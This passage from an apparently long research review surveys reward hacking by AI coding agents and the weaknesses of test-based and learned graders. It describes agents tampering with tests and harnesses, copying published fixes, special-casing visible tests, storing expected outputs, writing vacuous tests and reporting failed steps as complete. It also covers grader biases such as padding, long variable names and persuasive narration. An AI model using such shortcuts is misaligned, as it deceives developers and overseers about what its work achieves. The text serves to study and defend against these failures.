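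| Sonnet 4 | Yes | Differs on an input stated in the issue | 4 | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | Differs on some input | 28, 29, 28 | 57.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | Differs on an input stated in the issue | 12, 11, 9 | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | Differs on some input | 14, 18, 15 | 32.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | Differs on an input stated in the issue | 5, 7, 3 | 10.2% |

The 32.0% is an average over three runs by a stronger attacker with less information, so it should be compared with the 57.8% rather than with Sonnet 4's rates. Without a reference to avoid, Sonnet 5.5 often returned the real fix. Copies made up 28 of its 91 passing patches, compared with 6 of 141 when it was given the excerpt. It may have memorized some fixes from its training data. An audit that didn't compare patches with the real fix would have counted all these copies as exploits.

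More attempts also raise the rate. Sonnet 5.5 got wrong code past the tests at least once on 35 of the 49 tasks over its three runs with the excerpt. Every attacker in the table saw the fail-to-pass tests, which the usual setup hides from agents during training.

The sample is also small. Even if the 49 tasks were drawn at random, 11 successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 36%, and they come from only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories. On R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, Rajan could judge 16 tasks and found exploits on 2 to 4 of them. SWE-bench Pro V2 still had exploits on 23 of 100 sampled tasks after its maintainers had spent 404 hours repairing it. On another 35, a patch passed but the checks could not determine whether it was correct.

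Rajan examined whether weak tests inflate published scores by looking at 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Sonnet 5.5 had exploited 28 of the benchmark's tasks in its first run, and the submissions solved those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than others of similar difficulty. The gap was nearly as large, at 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 passed by any means, honest or not, so most of it is explained by some tasks being easier to pass. After allowing for this and pooling the three runs, Rajan still found a modest association between a task's exploitability and how often the submissions solved it (*p* = 0.014).

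### Wrong patches among ordinary passes

Agents that try to solve their tasks also produce wrong patches that pass. Rajan examined the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent fine-tuned on 5,016 trajectories that had all passed their tests. Rajan checked 873 patches from 12 repositories, one per task. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes, and the total rises to 92 (10.5%) when patches that a second model judged wrong are included. One of the wrong fixes checked for the test's random seeds and returned stored answers. Another removed security checks from a login service.

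The 873 patches exclude those identical to the reference, about 7% of those Rajan extracted, so the rate among all rewarded patches is slightly lower. The same procedure gave a rate of 5.4% for the trajectories released with R2E-Gym, and a stricter review of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces gave 2.3%. No human labelled any of these cases.

The rate is almost nine times as high when it includes every patch that behaves differently as when it includes only those judged wrong, so most of the result depends on how the reviewers treat differences. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies to establish what each kind of test can support. A reproduction test shows that a patch repairs one example of the fault. Regression tests show that certain older behaviours still work. A differential test runs the patch and the reference on the same input, and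 can reveal a fault that neither of the others covers. But the reference may contain choices that the task did not require, so a patch that differs from it may be just as good.

The PatchDiff study examined 877 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, written by three agents. Running all the developers' available tests, instead of only those the benchmark selects, exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%). Differential tests flagged 260 (29.6%), including 215 that the developers' tests had missed. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain, so anywhere from 29% to 95% of the inspected patches could be wrong.

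*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this uncertainty by starting from the task description. An auditing agent splits the description into separate requirements, looks for those that the official tests miss, and writes a test for each suspected violation. The new test must fail on the agent's patch and pass on the reference solution, which guards against faulty tests. A second agent then discards any test that checks something the description doesn't ask for, without using the reference to infer what the task requires.

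Of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, the procedure refuted 1,545, or 34.4%. This overall rate depends heavily on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 newly written tasks that supplied 80% of the refutations. The rate was 43.5% on DeepSWE, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Without DeepSWE, the overall rate is 18.6%. DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its tests were written by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests.

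Rajan also audited DeepSWE but confirmed only 12 (0.9%) of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models as wrong. However, 542 of the patches (40.3%) differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the task, close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues refuted. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of the 542 were wrong. A stricter review of those 47 confirmed 12 as wrong, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. The audits used different attempts, but the gap between their results seems to come mainly from which differences they counted as errors. Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound, and the 43.5% relies on one model's reading of each task description. The true rate probably lies between them, and narrowing the range would require people who know what the tasks require.

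### Why better tests are hard to write

One way to deal with a wrong patch is to add a test that rejects it. When Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests, 65 of the 105 that ran to a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Used as rewards, they would have penalized the correct repair. A model's claim that a new test blocks an exploit was also unreliable. Of the 61 such claims that Rajan could check by running the tests, 30 were wrong. In the clearest comparison, the model reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

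Results improve when the procedure discards every test that the reference solution fails and checks the rest against the wrong patch. Rajan confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data and obtained working tests against 290 of them. But each test blocks one known patch, and the next agent may make a different mistake.

Tests used in training also have to work on patches that their writer never saw. Yao and colleagues tried this with a reduced version of their method, which audits up to three attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It recovered 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at 15.4% of the cost. But only 49.2% of its refutations matched the full audit's, so many of the patches the reduced version rejected may have been acceptable. SWE-ABS, a method that writes tests before seeing any attempt, recovered 9.9% of the full audit's refutations.

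Some added tests pass only code that makes the same choices as the reference solution. Wu and colleagues report that the developers of SWE-ABS found such tests on 53 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and had to revise or remove them. SWEPatchTest, a benchmark for generated tests, requires the tests for each task to reproduce the original fault, accept every sampled correct patch and reject every sampled wrong one. The best main configuration met all three requirements on 9.21% of 619 tasks, although it reproduced the fault on 59.29%. The benchmark labels patches as correct or wrong using the source benchmarks' official tests, so a wrong patch that passes those tests counts as correct.

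### From an available exploit to a learned one

An audit can prove that a wrong patch would earn the reward, but it can't show that an agent will find that patch during training. The attackers in Rajan's main audit were told to cheat and could read the tests. An agent in training usually isn't told to cheat and can't read the tests, and GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after the agent has produced it. The strength of that reinforcement also depends on how often honest attempts succeed, which an audit of single patches doesn't record.

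A low rate is not much reassurance either, because the attackers made a few attempts per task and never learned from the results, while a policy in training makes many attempts and changes after each round. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment, without any training, in which agents revised their patches in response to tests that another program had generated. The share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for one model and from 33.0% to 35.9% for another. Even this brief exposure to feedback changed what the audit would have measured. Measuring the effect of longer exposure requires training records and controlled runs.

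## Shortcuts recorded in test-graded training

*The Verification Horizon* records shortcuts that agents tried on training tasks. The Qwen team reviewed full trajectories of its Qwen-Turbo model on tasks from its reinforcement learning data, where tests on the final code determine the reward.

The team had already closed some obvious loopholes. It had stripped each repository's history of every commit (saved change) made after the original pull request, since a later commit could contain the fix. It had also turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

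### Seven behaviours in Qwen's training tasks

Some agents looked for an existing solution. In repository-history mining, the agent searches the project's past commits for traces of the fix. In external fix lookup, it searches the internet for the issue, pull request or commit where developers solved the problem. Solution artefact retrieval means fetching or applying the fix itself. For example, an agent working on Cloudflare's Terraform plugin found the pull request that had solved its task and requested the code changes from it.

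Other agents interfered with the grading. Test-oracle tampering means changing the tests, their expected outputs or the rules for skipping them. Evaluation-harness tampering means changing the setup around the tests, such as time limits, library versions or the selection of tests to run.

Agents also fitted their patches to the grader. In visible-test overfitting, the agent writes code that special-cases the inputs or settings of tests it can read. In evaluator-aware patching, it decides what to submit by reasoning about the grader instead of the bug. One agent debated whether to restore a test file, because the grader might have replaced it with its own version.

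Qwen-Turbo resolved 59.99% of all attempts. The last column below shows the share of passing attempts that showed each behaviour, calculated from the other figures.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Resolved | Points above or below 59.99% | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 | 25.8% |
| Repository-history mining | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 | 19.9% |
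| Evaluator-aware patching | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 | 8.3% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 | 5.7% |
| External fix lookup | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 | 7.2% |
| Solution artefact retrieval | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 | 5.2% |
| Test-oracle tampering | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 | 2.9% |

The paper doesn't report how often the behaviours occurred in the same attempt, so we can't add the rows to find the share of attempts with at least one shortcut.

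### What the resolved rates can tell us

Attempts that retrieved a solution passed almost 13 percentage points more often than the rest, which had a pass rate of 59.4%. The 59.99% baseline includes both groups. More than a quarter of the attempts that retrieved a solution still failed. The official fix passes the tests in every task the team kept, so the agents in these failed attempts presumably found the wrong change, used only part of it or never applied it.

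Harness tampering is associated with a low resolved rate, but it may not lower the chance of passing. An agent that is already failing has more reason to change the test setup, so tampering may be concentrated on hard tasks. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at easy tasks and 1,000 at hard ones. Without tampering, 80% of easy attempts and 10% of hard attempts pass. With tampering, 90% and 30% pass. If the agent tampers in 2% of its easy attempts and 20% of its hard ones, only 35% of the tampering attempts pass overall, compared with 49% of the others, even though tampering helps on both kinds of task. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it would tend to reinforce the tampering.

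Differences between tasks could also exaggerate the benefit of retrieving a solution. An agent can fetch a fix from the internet only if the network is on, and the team left it on only for tasks that needed it. If those tasks are easier than average, the difference in difficulty accounts for some of the 13-point gap. Comparing attempts at the same task would help separate the two effects, but the published rates pool all tasks.

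The earlier hardening also affects the results. With the later commits removed, searching the history seldom reveals the fix, so the 56.55% resolved rate is weak evidence of how well history mining would work in an unprotected repository. It is also weak evidence of how well test tampering would work if the grader restores the original tests before running them.

Some of these attempts may have been innocent. Developers routinely read a project's history, and a correct fix may require a different library version. In one of the paper's examples of test-oracle tampering, an agent noted an instruction not to modify the tests, then created a new file in the test directory to reproduce the bug. An automated reviewer assigned the labels, so the frequencies depend on how it classified such cases.

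The table also doesn't track behaviour over time, so it can't show whether training made any behaviour more common. But a behaviour can be reinforced without having an above-average success rate. About a quarter of the passing attempts showed visible-test overfitting, and a pass-or-fail reward gave those attempts the same credit as clean repairs. The Qwen team later penalised suspicious behaviour during training, which allowed a controlled comparison.

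### Long tasks with visible tests

Qwen's tasks involve changes to existing projects, whereas in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) agents had to write whole programs, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each of the 30 tasks, the agent received a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. A held-out suite, which the agent never saw, tests combinations of those features that the specification also requires. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

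The study covers about 2,000 runs of OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode. Search programs called the agents repeatedly to improve their code, without training the models, and two of the three search programs used the visible score to decide which version to keep or develop further. This favors code that passes the visible tests, much as best-of-k selection does.

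Agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points for tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

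In the most extreme case the paper describes, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up each program and returned the stored result, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

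Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits of this kind. Far more often, features worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that its code for joining tables had added. The paper counts this as reward hacking, but an agent that tried honestly and lacked the skill to connect the parts would produce the same gap between visible and held-out scores.

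The paper's case study supports this objection. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a C compiler under human supervision, working against a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, although nobody had optimised it against the visible tests. The gap arose mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs. A gap therefore measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, but it doesn't show whether the agent was gaming the tests.

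Adding tests of combined features to the visible suite helped on some tasks. The gap on a database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help when the agent can do the work but has had no signal to do it, and can widen the gap when the work is too difficult.

In an earlier study in the paper's appendix, the gap between apparent and real improvements was wider after longer searches. Models tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. They could see each kernel's speed in isolation, while a private evaluation measured its effect on the training speed of a full model. After ten steps, the share of tasks with an apparent improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. Some of this difference may not come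 from reward hacking, since a kernel can be faster on its own without speeding up the full training run.

The same study had models check whether their own searches showed signs of reward hacking whenever the visible score improved. The rate of visible score gains without real improvement fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the GPU kernels, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ten algorithm problems.

### When agents write some of the tests

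An agent can also earn an easy pass if its own tests count towards the grade. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested each of seven agents on 199 tasks in Scorch, an open-source framework for computing with large arrays of numbers. Most tasks required a new feature and tests for it. An attempt passed if all the tests in the repository then passed, including the agent's own. The existing tests checked that old features still worked, but only the agent's tests checked the new one. Pass rates ranged from 22.1% to 64.8%.

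An empty patch can meet this criterion without adding the feature, because it breaks nothing and the existing tests still pass. A broken feature can also meet it if the agent's tests pass whatever the code does.

Yan and Kjolstad therefore had two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, examine all 1,393 runs. The models checked for tests that always pass, weakened versions of existing tests, patches with no substantive change, and added tests that never used the requested function. They received the patch and the relevant tests and didn't have to decide whether the new feature worked.

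To limit bias, GPT-5.5 alone judged the runs of the agent built on Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude alone judged those of the agent built on GPT-5.5. For the other five agents, both judges had to agree. This produced verdicts on 1,173 runs. Converting the published percentages back into counts gives 74 runs with vacuous tests (6.3%), 17 with no substantive change (1.4%) and 8 with weakened tests (0.7%).

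Two agents account for most of these cases. The judges found vacuous tests in 25.5% of the Qwen3-Coder agent's judged runs, 17.9% of the Gemini 3.1 agent's, and none of the three Codex agents'. Empty or cosmetic patches made up 7.8% of the Qwen3-Coder agent's judged runs and at most 1.8% of any other agent's.

The judges often disagreed. Their agreement on the overall verdict was 0.367 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 87 of Gemini's 199 runs ended without a verdict. Rates for agents that only one judge assessed aren't strictly comparable with the others. The audit also includes failed runs, so it doesn't give the share of passes that were false. A vacuous test may be careless work rather than an attempt to fool the grader.

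Even careful tests can be based on the same misunderstanding of the task as the agent's code. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents 69 long projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's earlier code. In one project, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to lay out web pages that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public suite had two tests of such layouts, and the hidden suite had 22. Across the benchmark, agents reported 52% of the steps they failed as complete, without naming any shortcoming.

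### Shortcuts in finished models

Tests of finished models can reveal habits that remain after training, but not which training produced them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet inspected or altered the code that graded them. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the models did so in up to 100% of attempts at certain tasks where they could see the scoring code.

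Newer models still cheat in METR's tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR recorded its highest cheating rate for any publicly tested model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Because of the cheating, METR could not reliably measure the model's ability. Its estimate of how long a task the model could complete, in human working time, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating.

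The security company Gray Swan found large differences in reward hacking between models across 25 test scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates cover reward hacking in general, not test exploitation in coding specifically. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments independently, but it developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it also assesses.

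Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes more direct evidence that faulty training tasks can teach such habits. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model also hacked other graded tasks. It behaved no worse than the ordinary model in alignment tests without grading, but it would carry out harmful requests if it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and if the grader was clearly visible.

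In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### What the graders left unchecked

Developers can look for these weaknesses before agents do. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders while building their benchmark. In one attack, an encryption function stored its previous answers and appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution, because the grader timed it on repeated inputs. The team then changed the grader to vary the inputs on every call. Another early grader accepted a project that had only turned off warnings about outdated code. Because the benchmark's developers devised these attacks, the results don't show how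 often agents would use them.

The table below includes only behaviour recorded in agents. The Qwen rates are shares of all attempts, including failed ones, and the TensorBench rates are shares of judged runs.

| Shortcut | What the grader didn't check | How researchers observed it | How common it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up or copying the published fix | Whether the agent worked out the repair | Automated review of trajectories in *The Verification Horizon* | Lookup 7.03%, retrieval 4.32% |
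| Searching repository history for the fix | Where the repair came from | The same Qwen review | 21.11% |
| Changing the test setup | Whether the original setup was still in place | The same Qwen review | 8.25% |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | Whether the original tests were intact | Qwen review, and two model judges in Yan and Kjolstad | 3.69% in the Qwen review, 0.7% in TensorBench |
| Fitting code to visible tests | Behaviour on other inputs | Qwen review | 30.00% |
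| Choosing a patch by guessing how the grader works | The agent's reasons for the change | Qwen review | 8.78% |
| Storing expected outputs | Programs outside the visible suite | Held-out tests and manual inspection by Zhao and colleagues | Rare |
| Building features that fail in combination | Features used together | Held-out tests and manual inspection by Zhao and colleagues | The most common failure they found |
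| Adding tests that always pass | Whether the agent's tests could fail | Two model judges in Yan and Kjolstad | 6.3% overall, 0% to 25.5% by agent |
| Submitting no substantive change | Whether the requested feature existed | Two model judges in Yan and Kjolstad | 1.4% overall, 0% to 7.8% by agent |

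## Surface features that win credit from learned graders

A learned verifier usually reads an agent's work without running it, so the agent can raise its reward by changing how the work looks. Some researchers have found these surface features by training an agent on a model's scores and examining what it began to produce. Others have tested a fixed grader on altered or carefully chosen material. These tests show only that a feature would earn credit if an agent produced it, while a training run can show that an agent finds and exploits it.

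### Longer code for web pages

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained a model to write web pages under three judges. Two were static and could see only source code and fixed screenshots. Under these, the model wrote more and more CSS (which styles a page) and JavaScript (which makes it respond to the user), and its scores rose. Under the third, interactive judge, which operates the page in a browser, output length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher. The paper shows the effect in training curves but doesn't quantify it.

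Extra code does little to raise the interactive judge's score unless it changes what happens on the page. If a menu doesn't open, the recording shows that, however elaborate the menu's code is. The Qwen team says the judge resists padding because the reward is based on behaviour instead of source code. But the judge model receives the source code along with frames from the recording, so long code could still influence it somewhat. An agent might also learn which actions the judge usually tries and neglect the rest of the page.

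The static judge had looked reliable before training. Across 671 tasks, its ranking of eight models closely matched the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on the judge model. But it agreed with people in only 34% to 41% of 15,698 comparisons between individual pages, although ties may explain some of the disagreement. Ranking models averages out errors over hundreds of tasks, whereas GRPO depends on the individual comparisons because it compares attempts at the same task.

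The team also used the interactive judge to pick the best of four pages for further fine-tuning. This raised an intermediate Qwen3.7-Plus model from 78 to 84 on a human-scored benchmark. The result shows that the interactive judge selects useful training examples, but the experiment didn't test whether it selects better ones than a static judge would.

### Code strings instead of an answer

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference list written by people. It checks identifiers and other exact values by rule, and a language model judges whether free text matches the reference. In search tasks, the only action that changes something is the final message to the user, so the reward depends heavily on the language model's judgement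 of that message.

When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with this verifier, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. In one task, it had to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It sent code full of nested conditions and counters that named nobody, and the judge accepted it. They say the code overwhelmed the judge. They added a check on message style, which is the same for every task, and report that it stopped this hacking in later experiments, but they give no rates for before or after. A style check wouldn't catch a wrong name in a well-written sentence.

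On 450 hand-labelled trajectories, the verifier agreed with the human labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the trajectories it accepted were correct. When a language model received all the actions and criteria in one prompt, only 53% of the trajectories it accepted were correct. The trajectories came from various models attempting the benchmark, not from an agent being trained against the verifier, so the 99% figure doesn't measure how well the verifier withstands such an agent.

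### Long, orderly solutions to maths problems

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained models on mathematical problems with the product of these scores as the only reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level exercises, compared with 71.1% after ordinary GRPO with an automatic answer checker. On the harder MATH-500 set, it solved 14.2% instead of 39.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model lost less than one percentage point on either set. Its training updated only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how far it could learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

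Agrawal and colleagues compared high-scoring wrong answers with low-scoring ones to find out what the reward model overvalued. The high-scoring answers generally had more words and steps, and they overused certain stylistic and structural words. In one example, an answer about circles inscribed in squares had neatly numbered steps but made a basic reasoning error.

If each step scores at most 1, an extra step can only lower the product of the scores or leave it unchanged, so the multiplication can't explain why the high-scoring answers were longer. Ten steps that score 0.9 give a product of 0.35, while ten that score 0.99 give 0.90. The long wrong answers must therefore have scored close to 1 on almost every step, which suggests that the reward model overrated their style.

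Scores from another reward model support this explanation. On hard problems, the hacked model's answers averaged 0.51 under the reward model used in training but only 0.03 under Math-Shepherd, another process reward model. Answers from a model trained with Agrawal and colleagues' method averaged 0.20 under the training reward model and 0.14 under Math-Shepherd. Only about 1.7% of each model's answers were correct, so the higher Math-Shepherd score didn't mean more correct answers.

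The VeriGate method ignores the process reward model whenever the answer checker accepts some attempts in a group and rejects others. It uses the process reward model's step scores only if every attempt fails. Adding this gate alone to the multiplied reward brought GSM8K accuracy back to 71.0%, and the full method reached 72.1%. Many groups would still be rewarded using the step scores, since the smaller model produced no correct attempts on 45.6% of the MATH problems before training. For coding agents, VeriGate would also need tests that developers can trust.

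VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, then normalises these sums across the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the resulting advantages don't change if a stylistic habit shifts or rescales every sum in the group equally, but the proof doesn't cover a habit that appears in only some attempts. The sums can also favour longer attempts. Suppose a group contains a two-step attempt and a four-step attempt, and every step scores 0.5. The first step of the short attempt gets a sum of 1.0 and an advantage of −0.16, while the first step of the long attempt gets 2.0 and +1.72. In the experiments, VeriGate still produced far fewer high-scoring wrong answers than the multiplied reward did.

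### Criteria that are only partly met

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rubric, which divides a judgement into small questions, leaves less room for style to affect the grade. The tests used questions in medicine and science, not code. During training, a single verifier marked which criteria each answer met. At regular checkpoints, a panel of three stronger models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

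The weak training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria in medicine and 75.8% in science. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on about 92% in both fields. In science, the weak verifier's errors mostly gave undeserved credit, with 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured hacking by looking at criteria that the training verifier had rejected at one checkpoint and accepted at the next:

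exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly accepted criteria

For example, if the verifier newly accepts criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject the one with weight 5, the rate is 50%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count, which makes the measure conservative.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
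|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some criteria may be newly accepted because the verifier is inconsistent, not because the policy learned anything. A borderline criterion can fail at one checkpoint and pass at the next even though the answer is no better. Once real improvement slows, these flips make up a larger share of the total, so they could account for part of the rise. But other measurements also point to hacking. Under the weak verifier, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the weakly graded model peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strongly graded model was still improving at the end.

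GPT-5.4 sorted 53,447 criteria that verifiers had wrongly marked as met by the cause of the error. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same. Similar errors could occur with rubrics for code, such as when a criterion requires a patch to handle both empty lists and empty dictionaries and the verifier accepts one that handles only lists.

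Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without it. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write as though it had the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and showed when improvement had stopped. However, it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

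Faults in the rubric remained even with the strong verifier. In medicine, the models on the judging panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, which rewards adding material and rarely penalises errors. The answers did become longer and contain more false claims, but the study didn't vary the mix of criteria, so it didn't establish that this was the cause.

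### Plausible patches with something missing

The remaining features come from studies of fixed graders. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether weaker models can review a stronger agent's patches. Its main set contains 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 at repository issues. Of these, 101 failed the official tests, and 76 of those left out some required behaviour.

To resolve one issue, an agent had to make a Django database filter accept only true or false. It added a check that the value was in `(True, False)` and wrote its own test. The patch edits the right code and looks complete, so a reviewer can miss that the filter still accepts the number 1, which Python treats as equal to `True`.

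Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine patches with omissions in a 32-attempt development set when it saw only the issue and the patch. GPT-4.1 had a 27% catch rate, which matches catching three of the set's 11 faulty submissions of all kinds. On another set, Llama accepted 64 of 137 submissions that changed no code. Even when shown the full trajectory, Qwen-2.5-32B caught only 17% of omissions.

Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers organised but unchecked notes on the requirements, the changes and what might be missing. With these notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of faulty patches, but also 86% of acceptable ones. Correct notes were far more useful. The researchers removed some logic from 15 patches, and Llama's detection rate on them rose from 7% to 100% when they told it what was missing. The reviewers could use accurate information about an omission but had trouble finding one themselves.

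GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on 122 further attempts when given the official test results. Those results also determined the correct labels, so the experiment mainly checks whether a reviewer can read a decisive answer. Even with such results, Llama rejected 10 of 61 correct patches in another set. In one case it claimed that the tests had failed while citing the line that showed a pass.

Guo and colleagues tried a more realistic repair with newly generated tests, using only those that failed on the original code. This system caught 76% of faulty patches but rejected 66% of acceptable ones. Of the patches that failed a generated test, 82% were faulty, but only 30% of those that passed were acceptable. In the whole set, 74% of patches were faulty and 26% acceptable. Unless the patches with usable tests were an unusual mix, the test results added little information beyond these proportions.

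### Narration and names

Guo and colleagues argue that confident summaries make omissions harder to see, but they didn't vary an agent's confidence while keeping its patch the same. More direct evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, whose trajectory verifier could rely too much on the agent's stated thoughts. Adding generated tests improved selection among finished attempts, but an agent in training could still adapt its stated thoughts to score higher with the verifier.

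An agent's narration often contains useful evidence. In Guo and colleagues' study, agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions the researchers had planted. A verifier that discards the narration loses these admissions as well as the false assurances. But training on the verifier's score gives the agent a reason to stop admitting omissions. Guo and colleagues also point to *SEVRA-BENCH*, which found that a persuasive description of a code change can lead review agents to approve the removal of a security fix.

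Renaming variables consistently is a cleaner test because it doesn't change what a program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) replaced the human-written names in correct and incorrect programs with random strings of 1 to 48 characters. For both kinds of program, one-character names lowered the judges' scores, while names of two or more characters raised them, and longer names raised them further. The paper suggests that the judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication, although random names usually make code harder for people to read.

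Under GRPO, an agent gains from this bias when only some of the attempts in a group use longer names. Developers could remove this advantage by standardizing all variable names before grading, but that would also remove any information that well-chosen names give the judge. Comments can also change how a program reads without changing what it does, but stripping them would remove useful explanations.

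The catalogue below covers the features described so far, and further searching would probably add more.

| Feature | How researchers found it | What the grader saw | Size of the effect | Repair and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer CSS and JavaScript | Training | Source code and screenshots | Shown only as curves | Operating the page in a browser kept length stable |
| Code strings instead of an answer | Training | The message, the task and a reference answer | No rate given | A style check stopped this hack |
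| Long, orderly solutions | Training | Each step of a maths solution | GSM8K accuracy of 31.2%, against 71.1% with an answer checker | Using step scores only when all attempts fail restored accuracy |
| Partly met criteria | Training | The answer and a rubric | Exploitation rate of 65% in medicine and 75% in science | A stronger verifier kept it at 15–28% |
| Plausible patch with an omission | Fixed grader | The issue and the patch | An 8B model accepted 9 of 9 | Generated tests helped catch 76% of faults, but the system rejected 66% of acceptable patches |
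| The agent's narration | Fixed grader | The whole trajectory | Not measured separately | Adding tests improved selection |
| Longer variable names | Fixed grader | The code | Scores rose with length | Standard renaming would remove the difference |

### Why these features earn credit

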